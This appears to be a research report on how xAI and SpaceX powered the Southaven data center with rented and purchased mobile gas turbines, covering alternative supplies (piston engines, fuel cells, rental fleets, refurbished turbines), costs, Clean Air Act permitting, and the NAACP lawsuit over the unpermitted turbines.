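**Existing buildings** saved xAI most of the time it would have spent on construction. The Colossus 2 warehouse dates from 2023, and the company later bought an 810,000-square-foot warehouse in Southaven for a third data center. Large empty warehouses are common near many cities, so another company could easily do the same. It would still have to install cooling and electrical equipment, which took xAI about as long as getting the generators.

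**xAI rented its first turbines** from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which owned about 600 MW of gas turbines in September 2025, of which about 400 MW served xAI. Solaris had ordered more turbines, and xAI accounted for 1,140 MW of its 1,700 MW order book. About 240 MW of that was for Colossus 1, and a joint venture owned 50.1% by Solaris and 49.9% by xAI would own the other 900 MW.

Rented turbines can be moved between sites. An attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center told Scientific American that temporary turbines disappeared from Colossus 1 at around the time similar ones appeared in Mississippi. Some of the 405 MW that reached Southaven in August 2025 may therefore have come from Colossus 1, a few miles away. A company with no turbines already in use could not count on such a quick delivery.

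Solaris alone could not have kept up with the later growth. It expected to have 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, but Southaven passed 1 GW at the end of April 2026. Solaris was also renting machines from other owners to meet demand. The final fleet had 34 TM2500 turbines from GE Vernova, 21 FT8s from Mitsubishi and 14 from Caterpillar's Solar Turbines. The TM2500s came from four generations of the model, which suggests the company gathered new and used machines from several places.

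A second buyer could rent turbines too, but it would have to compete for the ones xAI hadn't taken. In September 2025 Solaris had about 425 MW still uncontracted, and Ontiveros and colleagues expected xAI to take that as well.

Purchases became important in 2026. On April 30 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile gas turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, according to its stock market filing, which Cleanview summarizes. In the first quarter it had also signed agreements worth $925 million for other turbines, with deliveries through 2029. The $2 billion deal may have covered machines already at Southaven. If it covered all 1,200 MW that arrived from late March to mid-July, the price was about $1,700 per kW. That is somewhat less than the $2,157 per kW average for a new gas plant, although that average includes the whole plant.

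SpaceX could easily justify the price of the turbines. In May 2026 it agreed to rent about 325,000 chips at the two sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, so the turbines cost about seven weeks of rent. The chips would use about 740 MW even if all were the latest type at Colossus 2, so SpaceX would earn at least $20 million per megawatt per year, roughly twice the rental figure that Pandey and colleagues gave in 2025. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice.

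Any company with several billion dollars could make a similar purchase if it found a seller, but the stock of mobile turbines is limited, and SpaceX has just bought a good part of it.

**The former power plant site** gave xAI industrial land close to the warehouse. High-voltage lines also link it to a power station of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region. These lines do not seem to have sped up the project, since xAI took no power from the grid and built its own lines to the computers. The site's access to gas was probably more valuable.

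Cleanview writes that Colossus 2 has no connection to a large gas pipeline and only "a small domestic natural gas line". That cannot be true of the power plant. Turbines of this kind are a little over a third efficient, so producing 1 GW takes about 220 million cubic feet of gas a day, more gas than a million US homes use. The description makes sense if it refers to the data center in Memphis, which burns no gas for power. The turbines in Southaven most likely draw on a large pipeline that served power stations in the area before xAI arrived.

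This is the hardest step to copy. A second company would need a site with that much gas available at once, near a building large enough for the computers and in a state that would let the turbines run. Mississippi let xAI run them without air permits. The NAACP, a civil rights group, is challenging that decision in a lawsuit that a federal court allowed to proceed in November 2026 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*).

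xAI has at least shown that it can repeat its own method. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, in a letter to the US Environmental Protection Agency in April 2026, quoted a senior manager at the company who called the plan for Southaven a copy and paste from Colossus 1. The second site ended up with several times the generating capacity of the first. But the same company built both, with the same supplier and in the same metropolitan area, so its success says less about how a newcomer would do.

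### Replacing the temporary turbines

SpaceX plans to replace the trailer-mounted machines with a permanent plant of 41 turbines at the same site. Mississippi issued an air permit for the plant in March 2026, after about seven months of review. The plant would have 17 turbines of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and eight of 50 MW, or about 1.2 GW in all.

Construction is behind schedule. None of the permanent turbines was in place in mid-May 2026, according to Cleanview. The state counted at least 27 under construction in July, but supply-chain problems had delayed some of them. xAI was able to assemble 1.8 GW of temporary machines in a year, but it still had to wait for new ones.

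Because of the delay, the state agreed on July 30 to let 13 of the temporary turbines stay beyond twelve months. All 13 have pollution controls that the other models lack. The order also bars SpaceX from bringing in more temporary turbines and sets a shutdown date for each of the 69.

| Deadline | Turbines to stop | Nameplate capacity removed (MW) | Left on site (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2026 | 11 | 290 | 1,486 |
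| End of December 2026 | 16 | 286 | 1,200 |
| March 2027 | 7 | 210 | 990 |
| April 2027 | 11 | 295 | 695 |
| May 2027 | 13 | 380 | 315 |
| June 2027 | 2 | 45 | 270 |
| Mid-July 2027 | 9 | 270 | 0 |

SpaceX met the first deadline by removing the first 11 turbines from Southaven by August 31, according to *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026). In early December 2026 the order still allowed 58 turbines to run, but 16 of them had to stop before the end of the month. In November, Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for the permanent plant after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*).

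After the December deadline, the temporary turbines can produce about 1,200 MW, only slightly more than the computers and their cooling probably needed in June. Demand has grown since then. Musk said in the autumn that two more data centers at Colossus 2, called Gun Range and Spam, would start operating by the end of November and in December (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). Unless some of the permanent turbines are running around the turn of the year, SpaceX will have to find power elsewhere or leave computers idle.

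A larger shortfall could follow in July 2027, when the last temporary turbine has to stop. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have 1,531 MW of IT power in early 2027, which is more than the permanent plant could supply even with every turbine running. SpaceX has ordered five heavy-duty turbines from Doosan Enerbility, totaling 1.9 GW. Memphis's utility has also studied supplying the site with 260 MW to 1.1 GW, but xAI had not made a final request by May 2025.

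In *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026), SpaceXSI promises to fit advanced pollution controls to all of the company's mobile turbines. That would be an odd expense for temporary machines with only months left to run, so SpaceX probably intends to use at least some of them at other sites.

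## Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells that arrive sooner

SpaceX gathered its 69 temporary turbines at Southaven by renting and buying machines from several owners. Another company can try the same sources, or it can order piston engines or fuel cells, which have shorter queues than large turbines. How much power it gets depends on who already holds the spare machines and how quickly factories can make more.

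### How the machines make electricity

**Gas turbines** burn fuel continuously, and the hot gas spins blades that drive both a compressor and a generator. The compressor takes roughly half of the blades' power. Hotter gas yields more electricity from the same fuel but puts more strain on the blades.

An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. GE Vernova bases its models on GE aircraft engines, Mitsubishi on Pratt & Whitney engines, and Siemens Energy on Rolls-Royce engines. Aircraft need a lot of power from a light engine, so these machines are compact enough to travel on two truck trailers. A small industrial turbine works the same way, but engineers designed it for use on the ground. It usually runs cooler, which makes it cheaper to service but less efficient. The fleet at Southaven includes both kinds.

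Small turbines share a bottleneck with large ones, because both need single-crystal blades. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, which slowly pull apart at their boundaries under heat and load. To prevent this, a foundry cools the molten nickel alloy gradually from one end, so the whole blade solidifies as one crystal. The blade also needs internal passages for cooling air, so the foundry pours the metal around a ceramic core in the shape of those passages and dissolves the core afterwards.

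Pandey and colleagues consider blades and cores the scarcest parts of a gas turbine. Their alloys contain rare metals such as rhenium and yttrium, and China restricts exports of yttrium. Four companies make most of the West's blades: Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. They also supply makers of civilian and military jet engines, so 30 MW turbines compete for blades with jet engines as well as with 400 MW turbines. Small turbines are still easier to get than large ones, partly because ordinary trucks can carry them. The core of a heavy-duty turbine weighs 300 to 500 tons and needs special barges, rail cars or trailers.

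**Piston engines** for power plants work like car engines. The German engineer Nikolaus Otto invented the design in 1876, and manufacturers now make about 200 million engines of this type a year, according to *Otto Goes Behind The Meter* (Bryce, 2026). The piston moves down and draws gas and air into a cylinder, then moves up and compresses the mixture. A spark ignites it, and the expanding gas drives the piston down. The piston then rises and pushes out the exhaust. A crankshaft turns this up-and-down motion into rotation, which drives the generator.

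High-speed engines turn at 1,500 to 1,800 revolutions per minute and produce up to about 4.5 MW each. Medium-speed engines turn at 500 to 1,000 and produce 5 to 20 MW each. They wear more slowly but are far bigger. An 11 MW model can be over 14 meters long.

Engine makers can use cast iron, steel and aluminum for most parts and need nickel and cobalt alloys only in the hottest places. The gas in a cylinder is at its hottest for only part of each cycle, and coolant and fresh air carry heat away between firings, while a turbine's first blades stay in the hot gas the whole time. Many companies already make diesel engines for backup power at data centers, and a high-speed gas engine is nearly the same machine. Engines also tolerate heat and dust better than turbines and waste less fuel at 50 to 80% of full output.

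**Fuel cells** make electricity from natural gas without burning it. A solid-oxide fuel cell has a thin ceramic layer between two electrodes. At one electrode, oxygen from the air picks up electrons. The charged oxygen passes through the hot ceramic to the other electrode, where it combines with hydrogen from the gas to form water and gives up the electrons. Electrons cannot pass through the ceramic, so they return through an outside circuit as electric current. The carbon in the gas leaves as carbon dioxide. Because nothing burns, the cells produce little other air pollution, which makes permits easier to get.

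Bloom Energy, a US company, has nearly all the fuel-cell orders. Holbrook and colleagues count 3.8 GW of bookings for Bloom and 0.03 GW for its rival FuelCell Energy. Bloom combines stacks of about 1 kW into 65 kW modules, and puts five modules into a 325 kW unit. A stack lasts five or six years before Bloom has to replace it.

### Size, wait and cost

| Machine | Unit size | Lead time | Installation | Cost per kW | Efficiency | Cold start to full output |
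|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-mounted turbine | 16–35 MW | 1–3 months including installation, if one is free to rent | 2 weeks claimed; 7–11 weeks at Southaven | About $1,700 to buy; about $570 a year to rent | 33–40% | 5–20 minutes |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months in late 2025; now often 2030 or later | 2–4 weeks | $1,700–2,000 | 33–40% | 5–10 minutes |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months in late 2025, now longer; under 12 months for some used units | Weeks | $1,500–1,800 | 33–40%, usually near the lower end | About 20 minutes |
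| High-speed engine | 0.5–4.5 MW | 8–19 months for a 2 GW order placed in January 2026 | Weeks | $1,700–2,000 | About 40% | Under 10 seconds to 10 minutes |
| Medium-speed engine | 5–20 MW | 12–18 months | Up to 10 months | $1,700–2,000 | About 40% | About 10 minutes |
| Fuel cell | 325 kW | About 7 months planned for a 328 MW order in May 2026 | Weeks | $3,000–4,000 | 49–57% | Not published, probably slow |

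The costs cover the whole installation and come mostly from Pandey and colleagues' December 2025 survey. "Weeks" means the time to set up a single unit or a small group. A large plant takes longer because workers must also install its gas lines, cables and switchgear.

Pandey and colleagues put the efficiency of combined-cycle plants at over 60% and say this is 50 to 80% higher than that of a gas turbine alone, which implies 33 to 40% for the turbine. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that engines at a planned campus in Texas could generate about 750 MW from 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, which implies an efficiency of about 40%. Bloom's fuel cells use 6,000 to 7,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so the cells convert 49 to 57% of the fuel's energy to electricity. These figures are approximate, partly because engineers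 count the energy in gas in two ways that differ by about a tenth.

Companies buy fuel cells for quick delivery and easier permits. The fuel savings do not justify the high price. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, 1 GW of fuel cells burns about $100 million less gas a year than 1 GW of turbines, but costs about $1.6 billion more to build.

Turbine waits have lengthened the most since December 2025. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that turbine makers were sold out through 2030 because data center developers compete with utilities for the same machines. GE Vernova (2026) reported that its backlog and reservations had grown to 122 GW by the end of September, and it expects at least 130 GW by year-end.

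Some makers can deliver small turbines much sooner. JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes' Attention on Data Centers* describes an order for ten 28.3 MW industrial turbines for sites in Georgia and Texas, with the first due in 2027. Buyers willing to accept a less popular model may therefore get a new turbine years before those who insist on one from GE Vernova.

Engine waits have probably changed less. Pandey and colleagues put the wait for a piston-engine plant at 15 to 24 months. In January 2026 American Intelligence & Power Corporation ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar engines for the Monarch campus in West Virginia, with deliveries from September 2026 to August 2027. In October 2025 VoltaGrid and Oracle announced their deal for engines in Texas, and 11 months later OpenAI's campus there was close to starting operations. Both orders came before the second quarter of 2026, when AI companies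 and their suppliers ordered 20 GW of onsite equipment. A company ordering hundreds of megawatts of engines in late 2026 should plan on a wait of at least 15 months unless it can take over someone else's order.

Turbine prices have risen too. GE Vernova's chief executive said in April that the company expected to price its first-half 2026 orders 10 to 20 points above those of late 2025, according to a transcript from MarketBeat (2026). Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* forecasts a price of $600 per kW by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 level. That price covers only the turbine, so another 20% rise would add just 6% to the total cost of a $2,000-per-kW plant.

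### Rental fleets

Renting is the fastest route because the machines already exist. Rental companies publish figures only for their own fleets, so an estimate of the total has to start with the largest fleets.

Florida-based APR Energy owns over 1.1 GW of mobile turbines. It had 850 MW until early 2026, when it bought eight more turbines, citing growing demand from data center developers and utilities. Its *Mobile Gas Turbine Solutions* (2025) gives a deployment time of 30 to 90 days and states that a turbine plant needs about a third of the space of an equally powerful plant of small engines.

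Elon Musk bought APR in May 2026. Latitude Media's *What to know about Elon Musk's billion dollar turbine deal* (2026) estimates the price at about $1 billion, based on what a 5% shareholder received. That is around $900 per kW, half the cost of a new turbine plant, although the real price was higher if Musk also took on APR's debts. He bought APR in his own name, but he now controls both one of the largest turbine fleets and one of its most likely customers. APR says on its website that it supplied 375 MW to "the largest AI training system in the U.S.", which was probably Colossus.

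The other large fleet belongs to Solaris, xAI's first turbine supplier. It operated more than 900 MW in the first quarter of 2026, including machines leased from other owners, and expects to have 3.1 GW by the end of 2029. MarketBeat's *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that, as of April, three technology companies had contracted for over 2 GW of that 3.1 GW. One of them had just signed for more than 600 MW and expected its first power in late 2026, a wait of about eight months even though Solaris already had a fleet.

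Solaris has since enlarged a contract for over 500 MW into a 660 MW plant and added 20 MW for another customer, according to The Energy Mag's *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Reports $219 Million Revenue for Q2 2026* (2026). That leaves at most about 850 MW of the 3.1 GW for anyone else, and much of it will not arrive until 2027 or later.

The main rental contracts last 10 to 18 years, so the turbines will not return to the market after a year or two, as rented machines used to. A company that wants a short rental has to find an owner willing to turn down a much longer contract.

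Renting a turbine costs little compared with what a company can earn by using the power. Solaris's power business took in about $128 million in the first quarter while it ran just over 900 MW, or about $570 per kW a year. A company that rents out AI computers earns $10,000 to $12,000 per kW a year. The rent would equal the price of a new turbine after about three years, but a company short of power still has good reason to rent.

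A larger pool of truck-mounted turbines exists outside the rental companies. The most common model is GE Vernova's TM2500. *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by Thomas for his firm Cleanview, reports that GE Vernova has shipped more than 350 of them worldwide. At 25 to 35 MW each, they total roughly 9 to 12 GW. But some are old, and many belong to utilities and governments that bought them to prevent blackouts. Owners that still need them for that purpose might not sell at any reasonable price.

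### Refurbished and unused turbines

**ProEnergy** builds 50 MW generating sets from used CF6-80C2 aircraft engines, a model that powered many Boeing 747s. It buys the engines and overhauls their cores, so its supply of cores doesn't depend on the factory queue for new turbines. An overhaul can still need new blades, so this method only partly avoids the bottleneck.

Thomas found permits for 1,050 MW of ProEnergy turbines. Crusoe, a data center developer, plans 13 for a Google campus in Texas, and SpaceX's permanent plant at Southaven would have eight 50 MW turbines. The technology works, but these two customers have already claimed all the capacity in those permits.

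**Fermi America**, which is developing a huge campus near Amarillo, Texas, bought whole turbines that other companies no longer needed. Three came from an industrial plant in New Jersey and produce 135 MW in total, or over 200 MW with steam equipment. Six more were Siemens turbines, still in their crates, originally meant for a gas export project. Thomas gives their output as 478 MW, which probably includes steam turbines, because six machines of this model can't produce that much alone. Pandey and colleagues say a used or refurbished industrial turbine can arrive in under 12 months.

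An unused turbine may still need months of work. Hallador Energy has to send its 460 MW of never-fired Siemens turbines to the manufacturer's US factories for restoration before it can install them in Indiana, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). The inspection establishes the turbines' starting condition and makes them eligible for a standard service contract. A buyer could skip such work to save time, but a breakdown would be more likely.

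Purchases like these depend on luck. Each seller has only a few machines, and the buyer must redesign part of its plant around whatever it finds. These purchases can add a few hundred megawatts to a project, but a company that needs a gigawatt would have to find and inspect several lots at once.

### Delivery slots and stalled projects

A company can also buy someone else's place in a manufacturer's queue. Places come up for sale because some investors paid deposits for turbines without having a site for them, and other buyers lost their sites to local opposition or failed financing. Holbrook and colleagues cite a place that sold for 16% above the turbine's original price, or 46% above it including all the buyer's related costs. Buying a place typically brings delivery within about two years instead of five.

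The premium is small for an AI company. Paying 46% more for a $600-per-kW turbine adds $276 per kW, or $276 million for a gigawatt. A gigawatt of rented computers brings in that much revenue in nine or ten days.

Supply is a bigger limit than price. SupplyChainBrain's *AI Boom Has European Buyers Paying Extra to Secure Gas Turbines* reports that customers pay Siemens Energy 10 to 15% of a turbine's price to reserve a slot for about six months, and that more than 90% of these reservations become orders. Few reserved slots therefore open up for other buyers before an order is placed, and resales of slots after that depend on projects failing.

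Rental companies are also bidding for slots. In March 2026 Solaris Energy Infrastructure (2026) bought 30 slots from a private seller, for about 500 MW of turbines due between early 2027 and 2029. It also acquired Genco Power Solutions, which will add 400 MW between 2026 and 2028, including 100 MW already in use. The two deals cost about $620 million up front in cash, shares and debt, and Solaris expects to pay another $935 million, mostly to equipment makers. The total is about $1,700 per kW, close to the price SpaceX may have paid for its mobile turbines.

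A company with computers but no power could save more time by taking over a stalled project. Joule's off-grid campus in Utah was due to have 455 MW of Caterpillar engines by late 2026, but Thomas reported that its buildings would not be ready until 2027 and that no tenant had signed. Homer City, a planned 4.5 GW plant in Pennsylvania, expected its first turbines in June 2026 and had not announced a main tenant either. The company could install its computers at such a site, or try to buy the generators and move them. More projects will probably fail, since Thomas found that 60% of the 90 GW of planned onsite generation was still at the announcement or early planning stage in mid-2026.

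### New turbine makers

Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, also sells a 42 MW turbine derived from its planned aircraft engine. Crusoe ordered 29 of them in December 2025, a total of 1.21 GW, for $1.25 billion. Cully Cavness, Crusoe's co-founder and president, had said that the company had already "bought all the turbines we can get". Baker Hughes will supply the generators, according to Boom Supersonic's *Baker Hughes Secures 1.21 Gigawatt Generator Order*.

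Boom expects to deliver its first turbines in 2027. It plans to be producing 2 GW a year by the end of 2028 and 4 GW a year by 2030. These are ambitious targets for a company that has never sold a power plant, and it needs the same kinds of heat-resistant parts as other turbine makers. Boom has already promised the first 1.21 GW to Crusoe, so other buyers should not count on it before 2028.

### Retired military engines

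The largest claimed reserve of spare turbines is at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, where the US military stores retired aircraft. Thomas cites a US Energy Information Administration estimate that their engines could provide up to 40 GW. That is far more than the combined capacity of all the TM2500s ever shipped.

The estimate is a theoretical ceiling. The engines have been out of service for more than ten years on average, and nobody outside the military knows their condition. The Air Force may want some of them for spare parts. Companies would have to remove, inspect and overhaul each engine, adapt it to burn natural gas, and add a generator, controls and usually an extra turbine to drive the generator.

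If each engine produced 10 to 20 MW, 40 GW would take 2,000 to 4,000 conversions. ProEnergy's permitted projects involve 21 conversions, all of a single engine model that the company knows well. The military fleet contains many models, so engineers would have to develop a separate conversion for each.

The military expects to retire about 1,000 more engines over the next decade, or 100 a year. Converting all of them would add only 1 to 2 GW a year. Several companies are exploring such conversions, and one might get a pilot project running within two years, but a buyer who needs power by the end of 2027 should not count on any of the 40 GW.

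### Engine and fuel-cell factories

Piston engines are the likeliest source of several gigawatts within two years, because their makers are expanding quickly and depend less on scarce blades.

**INNIO**, which makes Jenbacher engines in Austria and elsewhere, could produce 3.5 GW a year in 2025 and plans to reach about 10 GW by 2030. Steady growth would bring it to about 6 GW in 2027. According to *Musk Becomes an IPP* (2026), a market briefing, INNIO raised $2.43 billion in a stock market listing in June 2026, so it should be able to pay for the expansion. But VoltaGrid alone is installing 2.58 GW of Jenbacher engines at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, almost three quarters of INNIO's 2025 capacity.

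In late 2025, **Caterpillar** planned to double its engine output from 2024 to 2030. It has since raised the target for large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. Its orders for just two projects, Joule's campus in Utah and Monarch, totaled about 6 GW. Each engine produces about 2 MW, and Thomas points out that nobody has run them in such numbers before.

Caterpillar also owns Solar Turbines, which made many of the machines at Colossus. Solar produced an average of about 600 MW of turbines a year between 2020 and 2024, and 1.2 GW in its best year. Thomas found permits for 2.7 GW of its turbines at US data centers, more than four years of output at the average rate. Caterpillar plans to raise its turbine production to two and a half times the 2024 level by 2030.

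**Wärtsilä**, a Finnish company that also makes ship engines, was more cautious. In December 2025 it had 800 MW of US data center contracts but planned only small expansions, because it wanted to see whether demand would last and to keep its shipping customers happy. By September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues listed it among companies expanding faster than GE Vernova and sending more of their output to data centers.

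Smaller engines are selling too. ERock, formerly Enchanted Rock, builds 0.5 MW generators around a V12 engine derived from a truck engine. Anthropic and Meta have each signed deals with it for 300 to 500 MW. In December 2026 the company agreed to supply another campus in Texas (Proctor, 2026, *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*). That campus will need about 1,000 generators.

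**Bloom** could make about 1 GW of fuel cells a year in mid-2026 and planned to double that by the end of the year. Oracle has agreed to take up to 2.8 GW, a campus in Wyoming plans to use up to 900 MW, and the cloud company Nebius has ordered 328 MW. Together, these could total about 4 GW, or two years of production at the planned rate.

But a new customer may not have to wait two years. Nebius signed its agreement in May 2026 and expected to start using Bloom's fuel cells before the end of the year, well before Bloom could have filled all of Oracle's order. Oracle's largest site, Project Jupiter in New Mexico, has had permit and gas pipeline trouble, which may let Bloom serve other customers first. A buyer of a few hundred megawatts could probably get the cells within a year, but an order for 2 GW would take Bloom's entire planned output for that year.

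Nebius will pay up to $2.6 billion over ten years for power as a service instead of buying the equipment. Bloom guarantees about 250 MW of the 328 MW installed. That is roughly $1,000 a year for each guaranteed kW, almost twice the rent Solaris collects per kW of its turbines, although Solaris's figure is for installed capacity.

Maintaining large fuel-cell plants will also take up some of Bloom's future production. Project Jupiter would contain about 2.45 million stacks. If each lasts five or six years, Bloom will have to replace or refurbish 400,000 to 500,000 of them a year for this one customer. That equals about 0.4 to 0.5 GW of cells, or up to a quarter of Bloom's planned output.

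### Running 2 GW on small engines

A 2 GW plant needs 500 engines of 4 MW or 400 engines of 5 MW, not counting spares. The same output takes about 57 TM2500 turbines, or more than 4,000 of the 450 kW generators that Meta is using in El Paso.

Pandey and colleagues assume that each engine needs a minor service every 2,000 running hours, so an engine that runs 8,000 hours a year would need four.

| | 4 MW engines | 5 MW engines |
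|---|---|---|
| Engines running | 500 | 400 |
| Minor services per year | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Minor services per week | 38 | 31 |
| Partial overhauls per year, one every 20,000 hours | 200 | 160 |
| Full overhauls per year, one every 60,000 to 80,000 hours | 50–67 | 40–53 |

The operator needs mechanics working every day of the year. If a minor service stops an engine for a day, about five engines will be down for servicing at any time. That removes only about 20 MW, or 1% of the plant's output, which is an advantage over large machines.

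The overhauls could cause more trouble. An engine is due for its first partial overhaul at 20,000 hours, which it reaches after about two and a half years, so a company that starts hundreds of engines within a few months will have hundreds due at almost the same time. It can spread out the work by overhauling some engines early and running others less, but it needs spare engines and a large stock of parts. It also needs mechanics, and data center builders are competing for the same scarce skilled workers.

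Turbines need service less often, but each job is more disruptive. Some suppliers deal with this by swapping the worn core for a refurbished one and overhauling the old core elsewhere. This works only if a spare core is available, and the turbine shortage makes cores hard to find.

### How much one buyer leaves for the next

SpaceX's fleet at Southaven peaked at 1,776 MW, nearly as much as the two large rental companies, APR and Solaris, had in operation between them in early 2026 (about 2 GW). Some of SpaceX's turbines came from those companies.

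Southaven had 34 TM2500s. According to the market briefing, APR owned 30 when investors bought the company in 2024, and it later added eight more turbines. Musk and SpaceX probably control between a tenth and a fifth of all the TM2500s ever shipped, depending on how many of APR's machines were already at Southaven. Their share of the TM2500s that owners were willing to sell or rent must be much higher.

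A second buyer that started in December 2026 would therefore find far fewer mobile turbines than xAI did in 2025. If owners elsewhere sold 5–10% of the remaining TM2500s within six months, the buyer could get about 400 to 900 MW, at a high price and from many sellers. That percentage is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a second buyer could get several hundred megawatts and a third would struggle to get as much.

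Some of the Southaven machines could return to the market, because all of them must stop running there by July 2027. Musk has good reasons to keep them for his own data centers. He might still rent some to a rival, since SpaceX already rents computers to Anthropic, but a competitor could not safely plan on it.

By contrast, factories make more new engines and fuel cells every year. A 2 GW order still takes a large share of any one maker's output, so that maker's next customer has to wait. But a buyer can split its order among several of the 22 manufacturers that have won large off-grid orders, if it is willing to stock parts and train mechanics for each model.

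## Permits and gas supply

A company can have rented turbines on site within one to three months. In most of the United States, an air permit for several hundred megawatts takes longer than that, and a new gas pipeline can take more than a year. A company that orders new engines and waits 15 months for them can apply for the permit and the gas supply when it places the order, and may have both by the time the engines arrive. Permits and fuel therefore matter most to a company that wants power within a year.

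### How US air permits work

Under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets standards and state or local regulators issue most permits. These regulators classify a plant by its potential to emit, the amount of each pollutant it would release running at full output all year, subject to any limit regulators can enforce. For gas-fired generators, the pollutants that matter most are nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. Nitrogen oxides, which help create smog, form when a flame heats air enough for its nitrogen and oxygen to combine.

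A 250 MW plant that runs all year produces 2.19 billion kilowatt-hours (250,000 kW × 8,760 hours). If it releases 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, it emits 219 million grams, or about 241 US tons. Holbrook and colleagues use this example to show how close such a plant comes to the most important federal threshold, 250 tons a year. With the same equipment, a plant of about 259 MW would reach that threshold, and a 1 GW plant would emit about 966 tons a year.

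| Potential to emit per year | Plant size that reaches it at 0.10 g/kWh | Where the line applies | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tons | 259 MW | Areas that meet federal air standards | Major-source review before construction |
| 100 tons | 104 MW | Everywhere | Operating permit, after the plant starts |
| 100 tons | 104 MW | Northern Virginia, Phoenix | Stricter review for polluted areas |
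| 50 tons | 52 MW | Chicago, Las Vegas, Salt Lake City | Stricter review for polluted areas |
| 25 tons | 26 MW | Dallas, Houston | Stricter review for polluted areas |

In a major-source review, the company must use the best available pollution controls, model the plant's effect on local air, and usually supply a year of air measurements. The public gets at least 30 days to comment. Regulators must decide within a year of a complete application, but a company without usable measurements may need many months to complete one. Smaller plants still need a state or county construction permit, but the review is lighter.

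The 100-ton operating permit delays a project much less. It gathers all of the plant's obligations into one document, and the company can apply for it up to 12 months after the plant starts. But combined-cycle plants also face the major-source review at 100 tons, because the EPA counts them as steam-electric plants.

In areas that fail the federal ozone standard, a company has to match the lowest emission rate anyone has achieved with similar equipment. It must also pay other polluters in the area to cut 1.1 to 1.5 tons for every ton it will add. The emissions threshold for these requirements is so low in Dallas and Houston that a single truck-mounted turbine could exceed it.

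States add their own rules. Virginia requires a permit for anything above 40 tons of nitrogen oxides, and air districts in California require controls starting at 10 pounds a day, which is less than two tons a year.

A company can stay below an emissions threshold by accepting an enforceable limit on its hours, fuel or emissions. Regulators call the result a "synthetic minor" source. This suits backup generators better than a plant that has to run all the time. Under a limit of 245 tons, the 1 GW plant above could run at full output for only a quarter of the year. To run all year, it would need equipment that emits about a quarter as much. If the company later asks to relax the limit and exceed the threshold, the regulator reviews the plant as if it were new.

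In January 2026 the EPA issued a rule that limits nitrogen oxides from new large turbines running steadily to 5 parts per million of the exhaust. Meeting the limit requires selective catalytic reduction, in which ammonia reacts with the nitrogen oxides over a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. Five parts per million is roughly 0.08 grams per kilowatt-hour, so even a plant that complies emits 250 tons a year at a little over 300 MW.

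AI computers make these limits harder to meet. Modern turbines burn cleanly only above roughly half of their rated output, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and a sudden drop in the computers' power demand can push them below that level. Permit applicants have to account for the extra pollution this causes.

### The dispute over Southaven

xAI avoided this process for its temporary turbines at Southaven because of Mississippi's 12-month exemption for machines on trailers. The exemption probably saved xAI at least seven months, the time the state took to review the permanent plant.

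Federal rules similarly exempt portable engines that stay at a site for less than 12 months. Holbrook and colleagues say this exemption applies only to piston engines. The EPA confirmed in its January 2026 rule that a separate federal emission standard covers turbines that burn at least 10 million Btu of fuel an hour, enough to generate about 1 MW. Every turbine at Southaven is many times larger than that.

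The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, in April 2026. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs accuse the companies of installing turbines without permits between August and December 2025. The complaint lists at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, which could emit an estimated 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties.

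The estimate implies an emission rate of about 0.36 grams per kilowatt-hour. At 0.10 grams, the same turbines would still emit around 480 tons, nearly twice the major-source threshold. Better pollution controls would have made the plant much cleaner, but without the exemption xAI would still have faced a long review.

xAI argued that it had relied on the state's view that the turbines were mobile and temporary. It also argued that private groups cannot constitutionally enforce the Clean Air Act, because enforcing federal law is the job of the executive branch. The US Justice Department separately asked the court to end the case, and the court refused on October 19. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) gives the other side's view of such suits. The group, which represents the NAACP along with the Southern Environmental Law Center, calls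 them an essential backstop for when regulators fail to act.

On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She agreed that Mississippi had "fairly notified" the company of its position, but held that the state's view did not bind the court. Mississippi's federally approved plan for meeting air standards adopts federal definitions, and she wrote that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under those definitions. She also rejected the constitutional argument, because citizens who sue under the Act do so in their own name over harm to themselves.

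The ruling removed one of xAI's main defenses but did not decide whether the company broke the law. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, saying that the US military relies on the company's Grok models for targeting. No later ruling appears to have changed the legal position by early December.

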